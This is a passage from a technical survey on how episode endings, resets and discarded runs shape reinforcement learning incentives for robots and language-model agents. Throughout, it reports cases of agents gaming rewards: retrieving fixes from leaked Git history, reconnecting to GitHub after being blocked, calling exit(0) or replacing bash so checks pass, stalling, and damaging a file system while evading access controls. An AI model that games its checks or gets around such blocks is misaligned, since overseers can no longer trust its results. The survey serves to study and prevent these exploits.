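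On SWE-Bench Pro sessions, the trained model solved 42.0% of the tasks, compared with 25.6% before training and 24.4% after conventional training on isolated tasks. Most of the improvement seems to come from practice with long histories, since a version trained on single tasks after the same kind of history, with no credit for later tasks, reached 41.3%. Training on sequences mainly reduced the amount of text the agent produced, by 21–41% compared with that version. When Froger and colleagues removed only the credit for later tasks, they found that this credit had added a small gain.

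### Learning without resets

Resetting a robot's environment completely often requires a person to put everything back. If the robot pushes a part out of reach, it may lose little reward in the current episode, but it can't begin another until someone returns the part. An agent trained to maximize reward only within the current episode has no reason to avoid this.

Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, trained two policies together, one to do the task and one to undo it. The system also learned to estimate how well the second policy would perform from a given state, and it stopped the attempt when the estimate was low, because the robot was about to do something it might not be able to reverse. This protects later episodes without giving the first policy credit for them. The method greatly reduced manual resets and led to fewer irreversible actions.

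*Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2021) argues that common benchmarks hide this difficulty by resetting the environment perfectly after each attempt. The paper proposes tests in which an agent learns without regular resets, as a robot would while learning to tidy a home. In one version, researchers then run the trained agent on ordinary episodes to check whether it has learned the task or merely kept its surroundings in a convenient state.

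### Answers left in software environments

For language-model agents, the best-documented leftovers are solutions to programming tasks. In benchmarks such as SWE-bench, an agent gets an earlier version of a project and must fix a bug that developers have already fixed. The projects use Git, a program that records every version as a "commit". The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that the original setup restored the old files but left the full history in place, so an agent could search the later commits and read the fix.

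The fault here is in the starting state, not in one episode changing the next. Every agent could receive a fresh, separate copy of the project, which satisfies the definition of a reset above, and still find the answer in it. The Center for AI Safety fixed this by hiding the old history until grading and giving the agent a new history with a single commit. It also blocked access to GitHub, the website that hosts the original projects.

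Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that in some internal tests, the company's model Claude gained an unfair advantage by examining the Git history from previous trials. Anthropic recommends starting each trial in a clean environment, partly because leftover files and cached data can also make several trials fail for the same reason.

Shared websites carry the same risk. *One Rollout Is All You Get* (2026) tests agents on the same web tasks in three rounds and restores the sites between rounds, because changes from one round would otherwise carry over to the next. The sites aren't restored between tasks within a round, so the order of the tasks could still affect the results. The study uses the same order in every run, which keeps comparisons between methods fair.

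### Did the agents learn to use what was left?

A leftover answer can raise an agent's score even if the agent never trained on it. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates three findings that auditors might confuse: the agent could reach an answer, the agent used it, and using it raised the score. The paper measures the increase as the score with the shortcut minus the score on the same task without it. An agent that opens a hidden file but submits work unaffected by it has used the exposed file without inflating its score.

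In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain found that 63% of Opus 4.8 Max's successful attempts on SWE-bench Pro had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. The model might have solved some of those tasks anyway, so the share of successes that depended on retrieval could be lower than 63%. If its overall success rate had been 50%, its rate without retrieval could be anywhere from 18.5% to 50%. Jain reports that scores dropped sharply after the history was sealed and internet access restricted, so at least part of the original score depended on retrieval.

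Sometimes the information that survives is in the model itself, where resetting the environment can't remove it. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a cricket-betting environment in which the agent won 61.8% of its bets, while well-calibrated market odds implied 57.5%. The difference is consistent with the model having seen the match results in its original training data.

To show that reinforcement learning taught an agent to use a leak, researchers need evidence that the agent did so more often as training went on. Several developers have reported such behaviour, with varying amounts of detail:

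- *Maco-RL* (2026) found agents retrieving fixes from Git history and copying code from leftover build folders during training. These attempts could earn reward, but the paper doesn't give a rate over time. The researchers removed the leftovers.
- *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) tracked a model during training on tasks that still contained later commits, and reports a tendency to earn reward by looking at them. The measure was the number of suspicious terms, such as a command that lists all commits. This counts attempts, including any that found nothing.
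- Adams, Patankar and Martin, in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, saw a model's SWE-Bench Pro score rise by 20% over a weekend of training, to about 64%, with no similar jump on other benchmarks. They traced the rise to later commits in the test tasks. The model could have learned the habit from similar leaks in its training tasks, or from a general tendency to search widely.

The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) gives the strongest evidence. The researchers had already removed the later commits and the links to GitHub, but as the model became more capable during training, it found other ways to get the fixes, such as reconnecting the project to GitHub or downloading another copy. The researchers then blocked any command that combined a link to a code repository with a tool for network access, and told the model why the command had failed. After improving this rule,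 they inspected the recorded attempts and found that the behaviour had effectively disappeared.

New methods appeared after the researchers had closed the easy route, which is hard to explain as a habit the model brought to training. But by then the answers were on an outside website, so this is better evidence that training can teach an agent to look for existing solutions than that it teaches an agent to exploit an incomplete reset. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes something closer to exploiting an incomplete reset. Agents searched the platform's own files and logs for leftover answers, and one attempt to get around the access controls damaged the file system and shut it down. The paper doesn't measure how often this happened or whether it became more common with training.

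An agent that remembers earlier tasks can also learn to use a leak without any change to its weights. In a pilot run with a faulty SWE-Bench Pro setup, Froger and colleagues' agents happened to find hidden commits during the first tasks of a session, remembered them, and solved every task from the third onwards. Agents that started each task afresh never did this. Froger and colleagues excluded the run from their results and give few details about it.

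In all these cases, the agent read something that already existed, which can raise its reward within a single episode. But ordinary training gives an agent no credit for leaving help for a later episode. Many language models learn by a method that compares a group of attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose eight attempts use the same container one after another. If the first succeeds and the other seven fail, the first scores 1 against an average of 0.125, an advantage of 0.875. If the first leaves its solution behind and the others copy it, all eight score 1 and the first has an advantage of zero. Helping the others therefore lowers an attempt's relative score, as it does in context swapping. A developer who instead selected whole models by their average score in reused containers would favour the ones that left solutions behind.

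## How do language-model agents exploit the end of a run?

A language-model agent acts by writing text, some of which the training loop runs as commands. Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, trained one to fix bugs in software projects. At each step, the agent issues a command, such as opening a file, and reads the output. A "submit" command ends the episode. A program then runs the project's tests and gives a reward of 1 if they pass and 0 if they don't. A model that solves maths problems has a simpler episode, a single response that ends when the model produces a stop token, which marks the end of its output.

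Episodes can also end in ways the model didn't choose. A run may reach a limit on tokens, steps or time, or a crash may stop it. Robot-training code can bootstrap at such a cut-off, but the group comparison that trains many language models has no estimate of future reward to bootstrap from. This method is called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In a group of $G$ runs, it gives run $i$ the advantage

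$$A_i = R_i - b, \qquad b = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j$$

The usual version also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every run in the group needs a reward, so the designer must either assign an unfinished run a reward or leave it out of training.

### Exits that look like success

When a program finishes, it returns a number called an exit code to whatever started it. Zero usually means success, and a test program returns another number if a test fails, so a scorer may treat zero as a pass. But if the agent's code runs in the same process as the tests, it can end that process before any test runs by calling Python's `sys.exit(0)`, which sets the exit code to zero. The scorer then records a pass.

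In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute trained models in coding environments with this loophole. They were replicating *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues. Both studies also left two other loopholes open. According to Golechha and colleagues, an agent could define an object that counts as equal to every expected answer, or add a file that changes the test report to "passed".

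The replication gave a reward of 4 for passing the tests and 1 for putting the reasoning in the required format. A model that can solve 5% of the problems averages 1 + 0.05 × 4 = 1.2 if it tries to solve them, and gets 1 + 4 = 5 if it exits early. The exploit therefore results from the incentive the reward creates, not from a learning error.

MacDiarmid and colleagues told their models about the loopholes before reinforcement learning, either in the prompt or through synthetic documents in an earlier stage of training. Models that learned to exploit the loopholes then misbehaved in unrelated tests. The misbehavior included sabotage and cooperation with malicious people, according to Yudelson and Ivanov's *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*.

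Golechha and colleagues repeated the experiment with four open models. When the prompt described the loopholes and forbade their use, all four models still learned to use them under most training settings. When the models instead learned about the loopholes from about 70,000 synthetic documents, both Olmo models learned to cheat but neither GPT-OSS model did. The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent than in Anthropic's study. One small Olmo model misbehaved in 65% of runs of a test about framing a colleague, but in only 12.8% on average across all the tests. A control model trained with the loopholes closed also drifted towards misbehaviour.

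The models in both studies already knew about the early exit, so the results show that training can reinforce such a trick, but not that agents discover it. Yudelson and Ivanov provide evidence that agents do discover such tricks. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b without hints or synthetic documents. In one environment, the tests differed from task to task, except that each was a command that returned zero if and only if the test passed. The researchers expected no single trick to work on every task, but both models found one. The models replaced the programs that run commands, such as bash, with dummies that always returned zero.

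GPT-OSS also called `exit(0)`, but neither exit-code trick became dominant. It more often overwrote the tests or looked up the expected outputs. Yudelson and Ivanov found almost no wider misbehaviour, so learning to fake a successful exit doesn't necessarily make a model misbehave elsewhere.

*iCoder-27B* (2026) describes a scorer that requires an explicit pass signal and treats anything else as a failure, so a program can't earn reward just by exiting early. A program could still earn reward with an object that compares equal to every expected answer, because the tests would run and pass.

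### What a discarded run is worth

Policy-gradient methods, which include GRPO, change the model's weights in the direction

$$\sum_i A_i \nabla \log \pi(\tau_i)$$

Here $\pi(\tau_i)$ is the probability the model gives to run $\tau_i$, and $\nabla \log \pi(\tau_i)$ is the direction that makes the run more likely. Masking a run removes its term from the sum. This has the same effect as giving the run a reward equal to the baseline $b$, which would make its advantage zero, regardless of what happened in the run. If the training code masks crashes and overruns, an agent does better to crash or overrun than to finish with a below-average reward.

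Suppose that out of eight runs, two succeed with a reward of 1, four fail with a reward of 0, and two crash. The advantages, before any division by the standard deviation, are:

| Treatment of crashes | Baseline | Success | Failure | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score as failures | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Count in the baseline, then mask | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Leave out of the baseline and mask | 0.33 | +0.67 | −0.33 | 0 |

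The bottom row has a simple interpretation. If $b$ is the average reward of the counted runs, then

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{counted}] = \mathbb{E}\left[(R - b)\nabla \log \pi(\tau) \mid \text{counted}\right]$$

The average update under this rule is proportional to the right-hand side. Training therefore raises the average score of the runs that count, and an agent can improve that average by getting bad runs thrown out. In the example task, an attempt scores −2 on average. If the agent could crash whenever an attempt was about to fail, and the training code discarded the crashes, only the 600 successes in a thousand attempts would count, and the average would be +10.

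The rule in the middle row makes crashes a little rarer, because the advantages of the six counted runs add up to +0.5 and so training reinforces finishing on balance. In the simplest case, where the policy chooses directly between endings, the pressure against crashing equals the full penalty multiplied by the share of runs that crash. That share is a quarter here, but if one run in a hundred crashes, the pressure is only a hundredth of the full penalty. In *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs*, kalomaze objects to this rule because the discarded runs still influence the baseline, and to masking in general because it "does not induce pressure" against anything.

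A similar rule helped the programs that evolved to crash a strategy game. In *Using Genetically Optimized Artificial Intelligence to improve Gameplaying Fun for Strategical Games*, Salge, Lipski and colleagues (2008) paired 128 programs at random and deleted the loser of each match until 32 remained. The survivors produced the next generation. A crashed game presumably had no loser, so crashing would have been as good for survival as winning, whereas a masked run is only as good as an average one.

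In one of these crashes, the program starved a hero until the hero was so weak that it recruited a unit of zero people. The unit's next loss reduced its headcount to −1. The game deleted a unit only when its headcount reached zero, so this one remained and crashed the game in battle. The unit also produced food and gold every turn and couldn't die. This could have helped the program win, so the crash may not be the only reason the program survived.

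The clearest controlled test of discarding runs in language models involved runs that cheated, not runs that crashed. *Steering RL Training* trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on programming problems where it could overwrite the function that tested its answer. Without a countermeasure, the trained model cheated 79% of the time. Discarding every run that had cheated reduced the rate after training to 0.9%, though the rate rose slowly during training. Penalising those runs instead reduced it to about 0%.

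Discarding therefore removed nearly all of the cheating, though a penalty removed slightly more. The researchers attribute the gradual rise in cheating to some runs that overwrote the function but also solved the problem. The filter kept these runs, so training reinforced the overwriting.

### Crashes the agent can cause

Designers have good reason to discard runs that fail because of a broken server, since those failures don't reflect the agent's behavior. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) found that 6–7% of runs were invalid because they timed out while disks were overloaded. Better disk management brought this below 1%. iCoder-27B's training process had treated such faults as agent failures, so its developers added retries. They masked any run they still couldn't judge and left it out of the baseline too.

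Masking is safe if the agent can't cause the fault. *SWE-Master* (2026), which trained agents to fix software bugs, masks runs whose container (the isolated environment for one run) fails to start. The agent hasn't acted yet, so it can't have caused the failure. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) uses a riskier rule, masking every run in which the agent's code exceeds a time limit. An agent with a weak solution could avoid a low score by writing slower code. For language-model training, deliberate crashes and deliberately slow code are inferences from the arithmetic here, while the cases observed in training involve agents that run on too long.

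Golubev and colleagues report that overlong runs often came from agents stuck in a repetitive loop. If the training code discards these runs, the agent gets no negative examples of looping, and they warn that loops can become more frequent as training goes on. They don't give a rate. The agent may be repeating a habit that training doesn't correct, rather than looping to escape a bad score.

### Over-long responses

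A response that reaches its token limit may contain sound reasoning and no final answer. Scoring it as a failure can punish the reasoning, while masking it removes the pressure to finish. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used variant of GRPO, tried both masking and a gradual penalty. Its reward is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, plus a term that depends on the response's length $|y|$:

$$R_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 0 & |y| \le 16{,}384 \\ \dfrac{16{,}384 - |y|}{4{,}096} & 16{,}384 < |y| \le 20{,}480 \\ -1 & |y| > 20{,}480 \end{cases}$$

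A correct answer of 18,432 tokens therefore earns 0.5, and one that uses the full 20,480 earns 0.

On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, plain GRPO scored 30%. Masking over-long responses raised the score to 36%, a change to the update rule raised it to 38%, and the gradual penalty raised it to 41%. The researchers added these changes one after another, so the gains don't show what each would do alone. According to the documentation that kalomaze cites, the best DAPO run didn't use masking.

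In later results, the effect of masking over-long responses depends on the token limit. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) trained a model in stages with increasing limits. Masking helped at the first stage, where the limit was about 8,000 tokens. At the last stage, where it was about 32,000, the model did better and wrote more concisely when over-long responses received a negative reward. This fits the difference between a time limit that only helps training and one that is part of the task. There is little reason to punish a solution for exceeding an 8,000-token limit that later stages will raise, but a model that will face the final limit in use needs to learn to finish within it.

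Masking can also make responses longer:

- *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) varied the share of cut-off responses that it masked when training coding models. More masking made responses grow faster and settle closer to the limit. Masking 30% of them had about the same effect on growth as masking them all. Performance rose quickly under full masking and then fell. Masking only cut-off responses that met further conditions, such as containing no repetition, was more stable and gave better final results.
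- *VL Norm* (2025) compared DAPO's two remedies on a number puzzle. Masking led to the longest responses and the gradual penalty to the shortest, and neither improved performance.

These results are good evidence that masking affects how runs end during training. They don't show that the models overran to avoid bad scores, because longer reasoning can also raise the chance of a correct answer, and masking removes a penalty for reasoning longer.

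Masking responses that exceed the length limit can stop learning if it removes too much data. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), many good responses were longer than the limit. Masking them discarded most of each batch and left too few runs in a group to compare, so the reward stopped improving. Raising the limit fixed this. *DLER* (2025) found that penalizing responses that exceed the limit also caused problems, because it made rewards vary more, which biased GRPO's advantages and lowered accuracy.

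Despite these problems, masking remains common for agents that use tools. rLLM, the training library behind the software agent DeepSWE, masks runs that exceed a length or time limit. NVIDIA's *SWE-RL (Stages 2.1–2.2)* filters out over-long runs for agents with up to 200 turns and an hour per task. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026) counts cut-off runs in the baseline and then masks them, as in the middle row of the table.

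### Grading unfinished work

SWE-Master shows why scoring every cut-off run as zero can also fail. Early in training, its agent sometimes kept writing and changing tests without submitting its work. About 20% of runs hit a limit and earned nothing. The average reward fell, and training eventually collapsed. But when the researchers graded the code left by the cut-off runs, they found that 24.3% of those runs had fixed the bug.

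They therefore submitted the agent's current code whenever the agent reached a limit, and halved the reward if the code passed. If a fix has probability $p$ of being correct, submitting it gives an expected reward of $p$, and continuing to the limit with the same fix gives $0.5p$. Continuing to the limit gives a higher expected reward only if the extra work more than doubles the chance of success, and even then the agent would do better to submit just before the limit. The environment displayed the number of steps remaining to help the agent do this. Training was stable with these changes, although the average number of steps still rose.

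Other recent systems use variations on this rule, some of which create odd incentives of their own:

- *FrogNano* (2026) gives 0.5 to a correct run that hits a limit. A correct run that finishes earns 1, minus a penalty that grows with the logarithm of its length. If that penalty ever exceeded 0.5, the agent would earn more by overrunning than by finishing.
- *SWE-MILE* (2026) reduces the reward of a correct run that hits a limit according to how early it reached a correct solution. An agent that solved the task at step 40 of 200 would earn 0.2, and one that solved it at step 180 would earn 0.9. This discourages pointless extra steps, but an agent that was going to hit the limit anyway would gain by solving the task later.
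- *RUBAS* (2026), which trains agents to act safely, gives every unfinished run −0.5, and deducts 0.6 from a finished one if its final response contains no reasoning. A finished run without reasoning would then score below an unfinished one unless the rest of its score exceeded 0.1.

These three incentives follow from the formulas and needn't have affected the trained agents.

### Running on

An agent can earn reward by prolonging a run if a harmless action earns a small reward and useful actions risk a penalty. *Learning to Present* (2026) trained a model to make slides with a set of tools. Calls to the tools that did real work could fail and incur a penalty. At training step 300, the model took two useful actions and then repeatedly called the tool that reviews the slides. After 1,000 steps, it spent all 35 turns calling the review tool without having made any slides, and collected a total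 reward of 0.35, or about 0.01 per turn.

The model learned to stall during training, but its average reward rose steadily from about −1 towards 0, which looked like progress. The researchers also took the variation in rewards at step 300 as a sign of healthy variety until they examined what the model was doing.

To discourage agents from inflating the number of steps, *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) penalises repeated commands, turns without any action, and commands such as `sleep` and `exit 0` that do nothing. The rules never give a positive reward, so an agent can't collect points merely by obeying them.

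Longer runs can result from errors in learning rather than exploitation. In *Singularity-Bench* (2026), AI agents trained other agents by reinforcement learning. The untrained model never hit a 600-second limit, while most trained versions did between 4 and 22 times. One trained model reached its output limit in at least one turn in 74 of 100 runs, compared with 24 for the untrained model, and solved 9 tasks instead of 33. Its training had several faults, including that tool outputs were removed from the training text, so a learning error is a better explanation than a reward for running longer.

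Extra steps can also be useful checks. *Termination Lag* (2026) measured what coding agents do after they have already made a correct fix. Checking took up 48–63% of the remaining steps and exploring the code another 15–29%. An agent can't see the tests that will decide its score, so it has a reason to check. But continuing is risky even if the reward ignores length, because some runs went on to break the correct fix.

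### Stopping too soon

A penalty for length can make stopping early worthwhile. Golubev and colleagues subtract nothing up to a threshold $L$ and then an amount that rises steadily to 1 at the maximum number of steps $T$:

$$R_{\text{length}} = -\frac{n - L}{T - L} \qquad \text{for } n \ge L$$

Here $n$ is the number of steps. Suppose $L = 40$, $T = 80$, and an agent has no solution at step 40. Giving up earns 0. If the agent continues to step 60 and then succeeds with probability $q$, it earns $q - 0.5$ on average, so it should give up unless $q$ is above 0.5. If it continues to step 80, it earns at most 0, even if it is certain to succeed.

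Their agent didn't learn to quit in this case, even though the reward calculation gave it an incentive to. In the second stage of training, which doubled the maximum number of steps, its runs grew longer and more of them ended with a submission. FrogNano avoids this incentive by applying the length penalty only to successful runs, so an agent loses nothing by continuing to look for a solution.

Premature stopping did emerge in two other training runs. *SWE-World* (2026) trained software agents with a model that predicted whether their work would pass tests, instead of running the tests. With a version of this model that didn't reason before judging, runs became drastically shorter after training step 20 because the agent had learned to submit short, invalid solutions that the model accepted. With a version that reasoned first, runs shortened only gently while the reward kept rising. The drastic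 shortening therefore came from bad scoring at the end of a run, not from a step penalty.

*RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that under continued pressure from a length penalty, a recommendation model eventually stopped reasoning, and its suggested queries lost their connection to the user's input. A response can be short because the task was easy or because the model guessed, and a penalty based on length alone is the same in both cases.

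Trained models also stop with plenty of time left. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) gave agents large budgets for open-ended research and engineering tasks. On the AutoLab benchmark, agents ended 65.6% of runs themselves, after using a median of 32% of the budget. On FrontierSWE, 77.4% of runs ended before the 20-hour limit. Agents tended to stop soon after submitting something, whether or not their work was still improving. On AutoLab, the last submission in a run was a new best 26% of the time, compared with 47% for earlier submissions in the same runs.

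*DeployBench* (2026) asked five models to set up published research software and recorded how each run ended. Of the 161 runs that the agents ended themselves, 102 had failed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded in 20 of the 25 runs it ended, while GPT-5.4-Mini succeeded in 3 of 45. Of the 65 runs that timed out, 13 passed the final check, so agents also sometimes kept going after they had succeeded.

Such measurements don't show whether an incentive in training caused the early stops. In a case from *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), Qwen3.7-max proposed a hypothesis, said it was ready for the next instruction, and ended the run after four turns and about 65 seconds. It had written no code and received a reward of 0 on this task, so the stop looks more like a habit from conversations in which a user replies after each stage.

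Sometimes the training loop ends an episode too soon. In *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025), an episode normally ended at the first malformed tool call. Showing a trained agent the error and letting it continue raised its average reward from 0.6986 to 0.7107.

Checking the agent's decision to stop can also help. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) tested a rule that accepts a stop only if the agent has evidence that the task is complete. Starting from incomplete work, agents under an ordinary controller stopped without such evidence in 40 of 66 runs, while agents under the new rule never did. On types of fault held back for testing, the rule raised properly completed runs only from 30 to 31 out of 36, so preventing a premature stop doesn't guarantee that the agent can finish.

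Stopping early is reasonable when the agent can't finish and each further step costs money. *BAGEN* (2026) ended runs as soon as the model predicted that it could not complete the task within its budget. This saved 28–64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, depending on the model, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

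## Which rules for ending and resetting keep the return well defined and hard to exploit?

Rules for ending and resetting should give every policy a well-defined return, and the policy with the highest return should be one the designer wants. A few mathematical conditions determine whether the returns are well defined. Whether the highest-return policy is one the designer wants depends on the task, and rules that meet all the conditions can still allow every exploit.

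### Conditions for a well-defined return

If every reward is at most $r_{\max}$ in size and the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1, every return is at most $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ in size. For example, with rewards between −1 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, every return lies between −100 and 100. A fixed limit of $T$ steps keeps returns between $-T r_{\max}$ and $T r_{\max}$ even without discounting.

A task with neither discounting nor a fixed limit needs more care. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis (1991), in *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, studied agents that try to reach a destination at the lowest expected cost, where a cost is a reward with its sign reversed. They call a policy proper if it reaches the destination with probability 1 from every state, and improper otherwise. Their main result requires that:

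- the destination is an absorbing state with no further cost;
- at least one policy is proper;
- every improper policy has an infinite total cost from at least one state.

A further technical condition holds for any task with finitely many actions. Under these conditions, some proper policy is optimal, and only one set of state values is consistent from each state to its neighbours. An algorithm that repeatedly updates each state's value from its neighbours' values will converge to that set from any starting values. If every move is deterministic, the last condition on the list means that every loop that avoids the destination must have a positive total cost.

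A free pause breaks that condition, because an agent that pauses forever never reaches the destination and pays nothing. Take the example task without a time limit or step cost, and let the agent either pause or make an attempt worth −2. The value $v$ of having this choice satisfies

$$v = \max(v,\, -2)$$

Every number from −2 upwards solves this equation. The correct value is 0, from pausing forever, but a learner that starts with an estimate of 50 will keep it, since pausing seems to preserve it. A step cost of 0.1 changes the equation to $v = \max(v - 0.1,\, -3)$, whose only solution is −3. The estimate then falls by 0.1 per update until it reaches −3.

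Bertsekas and Yu (2013), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problems Under Weak Conditions*, analyse the same choice between waiting and leaving for any pair of costs. If waiting has zero cost and leaving has a positive cost, the best policy is never to leave. If waiting earns a reward, as it does when an agent farms respawns, the return from never leaving is infinite.

A loop with zero reward can mislead a learner even when finishing is better. In an example from Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, the agent can earn 1 by finishing or move back and forth between two states for no reward. Finishing is best, but the Bellman equations also hold if the two states share any value above 1. A learner with such an inflated estimate rates staying in the loop above finishing.

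White covers discounted and episodic tasks together by letting the discount factor differ between transitions. Under some technical assumptions, a policy has a unique value in every state if it keeps reaching transitions with a discount below 1. Ordinary discounting meets this condition at every step, and an episodic task meets it at the transition that ends the episode, where the discount is 0. An endless pause without discounting doesn't meet it, because the discount stays at 1.

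None of these conditions makes a return hard to exploit. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the equation for the free pause becomes $v = \max(0.99v,\, -2)$. Its only solution is 0, which the agent gets by pausing forever. The 100-step limit in the example task also makes every return finite, but the agent still gets a higher return by quitting than by trying.

### Payoffs, reasons and a running clock

With a step cost of 0.1, quitting is still the example agent's best choice, because the designer scored success and failure but left the other endings at zero. An explicit payoff for every kind of ending closes this gap. If quitting and timing out both count as failures, the returns become:

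| Choice | Other endings score 0 | Quitting and time-outs score −20 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt the task | −3 | −3 |
| Quit at once | 0 | −20 |
| Pause until step 100 | −10 | −30 |

The new payoffs also deter the agent from stalling once it sees, after nine steps, that an attempt will fail. Stalling now gives −30, which is worse than the −21 for accepting the failure.

Discounting makes stalling worthwhile again. At $\gamma = 0.99$, counting from the ninth step, accepting the failure is worth −20.1, while stalling until step 100 is worth about −14.1 because discounting removes most of the penalty. Accepting the failure becomes the better choice only when the step cost exceeds 0.2, so a designer who uses discounting must check the payoffs and the step cost together.

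For the payoffs to work as intended, the training loop must also record why each episode ended. Suppose the loop cuts off half of all attempts after five steps to save computing time. A cut-off attempt has already lost 0.5 and would have lost another 2.5 on average, so its correct value is −3. If the code treats the cut-off as an ending with no payoff, it records −0.5, and the average for trying rises to −1.75. If the code treats it as a time-out, it records −20.5, and the average falls to −11.75.

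The record of why an episode ended has to come from something the agent can't write to. A scorer that infers success from an exit code lets the agent choose which reason is recorded. Some labels also require judgement. The Farama Foundation counts a robot crossing a boundary as a truncation if the boundary is only a physical restriction and not part of the task. In hide-and-seek, however, an agent can avoid losing by running out of the playing area, so the designer should assign a payoff to that ending.

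A penalty for timing out has no effect if the time-out never happens. If the clock and the step cost both stop during a pause, pausing forever is worth 0 and trying is worth −3, however large the penalty. The clock therefore has to run in the training loop, where the agent can't stop it. For a language-model agent, the designer has to limit elapsed time as well as steps, because one `sleep` command can last an hour and still count as a single step. With only a limit of 100 steps, the agent could delay for 100 hours.

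When a time-out has its own reward, the agent also needs to know the current time step. Gymnasium's TimeAwareObservation wrapper adds this to the agent's observations.

### Resets, leftovers and missing runs

An agent that can call the reset itself can abandon any attempt that is going badly. Suppose the example agent sees the outcome after nine steps and can use the tenth to restart within the same episode. A success is worth 9 after step costs, and an abandoned attempt costs 1, so ignoring the 100-step limit, the value $V$ of this strategy satisfies

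$$V = 0.6 \times 9 + 0.4\,(V - 1)$$

which gives $V \approx 8.3$. Nearly every episode ends in success, although the agent still succeeds in only 60% of its attempts. If only the training loop can reset, the same agent has to accept its failures and averages −3. Restarting is fair in a game whose rules allow it, but it gives a false picture of an agent that will get one chance.

Incomplete resets distort the return even if the agent does nothing to exploit them. If leftovers from earlier attempts raise the success rate in training from 60% to 90%, the average return from trying rises from −3 to 6. Quitting returns 0, so the agent learns to try, even though quitting would be better in a clean environment.

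Discarded runs also distort the return, because an agent that can crash on purpose can get its failures thrown out. Scoring the crash as a failure removes the gain. Automatically retrying the run doesn't, because the agent can then use a crash as a reset. Retries are safe only for faults that the agent can't cause. For other faults, the training loop should at least log each discarded run and the reason, so that the developers notice if the share of discarded runs rises.

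| Rule | Ending early | Pausing | Farming respawns | Using persistent state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff for every ending | Stops it if the payoff is low enough | Stops it if the payoff and step cost are right | Little effect | No effect |
| Recorded reason for each ending | Needed to apply the payoff | Needed to apply the payoff | No effect | No effect |
| Clock that runs during pauses | No effect | Makes the time-out arrive | Limits the number of laps | No effect |
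| Resets only by the training loop | Blocks escape by restarting | No effect | Blocks loops that use a reset | No effect |
| Full restoration | No effect | No effect | No effect | Stops it |
| No silently discarded runs | Blocks escape by crashing | Blocks escape by overrunning | No effect | No effect |

These rules are least effective against farming. If an item worth $x$ comes back every five steps during a pause, the example agent can collect it 20 times before the time-out. Its return is $20x - 10 - 20$, which is higher than the return from trying if $x$ is above 1.35. A shorter time limit would help, but the designer usually has to change the reward, for example with bonuses that cancel out when the agent loops back to the same state.

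### Three interfaces

Designers can build some of these rules into the interface between the environment and the training loop. For example, Gymnasium's two flags, `terminated` and `truncated`, indicate whether the learner should bootstrap after an episode ends. They don't distinguish success from failure or quitting, so the designer has to record that separately.

White's interface attaches a discount to each transition instead. If $\gamma_{t+1}$ is the discount on the transition from step $t$ to step $t+1$, the return is

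$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma_{t+1}R_{t+2} + \gamma_{t+1}\gamma_{t+2}R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Terminations get a discount of 0 and truncations keep the usual discount, so the training loop needs a separate signal to trigger resets. A small positive discount gives a partial ending, which White calls soft termination. Chane-Sane and colleagues similarly multiplied a robot's future rewards by $1-\delta$ after a violation.

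White tested several discounts on a simulated taxi that must pick up a passenger and drive to a destination. Each step gives a reward of −1, except a successful pickup or drop-off, and turning adds a small penalty, which is larger with a passenger aboard. With a discount of 0 on the pickup, the agent made fewer turns on the way to the passenger but then had to make turns with the larger penalty, for a total reward of −8. With a discount of 0.1, it took the later turns into account and scored −7.7.

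The taxi also shows how a misplaced zero discount can create an exploit. In another version, White attached the zero to the state of being at the pickup platform with the passenger aboard. Each visit to that state then excluded all later penalties from the return. The agent picked up the passenger, drove one square away, came back, and repeated this indefinitely without delivering the passenger. Going back was worth −2.6, which was higher than the value of driving to the destination.

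Hugging Face's *Simulation vs Production Mode* explains who controls the episode in OpenEnv, an open-source framework for building environments for AI agents. During training, an "orchestrator" calls `reset` and `step` and reads the rewards. The agent gets tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to software, and each tool call counts as an action. In production, when the agent is in real use, the server removes the web addresses for `reset`, `step` and `state` but keeps the tools.

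The project has a written principle that "Agents cannot reset". It came up in reviews of a proposal by burtenshaw (2026), in *[RFC 007] add Environment dataset (taskset) RFC* to connect environments to a list of tasks. Several automated reviews by the coding agent Claude Code objected that each call to `step` would move on to the next task, which could give the agent in the environment some control over what it works on. In the example task, an agent facing a problem with a 30% chance of success would have an expected return of −12 if it tried the problem. It would do better to take a throwaway action with a penalty of 0.1 that brought up an average problem, which has an expected return of −3.

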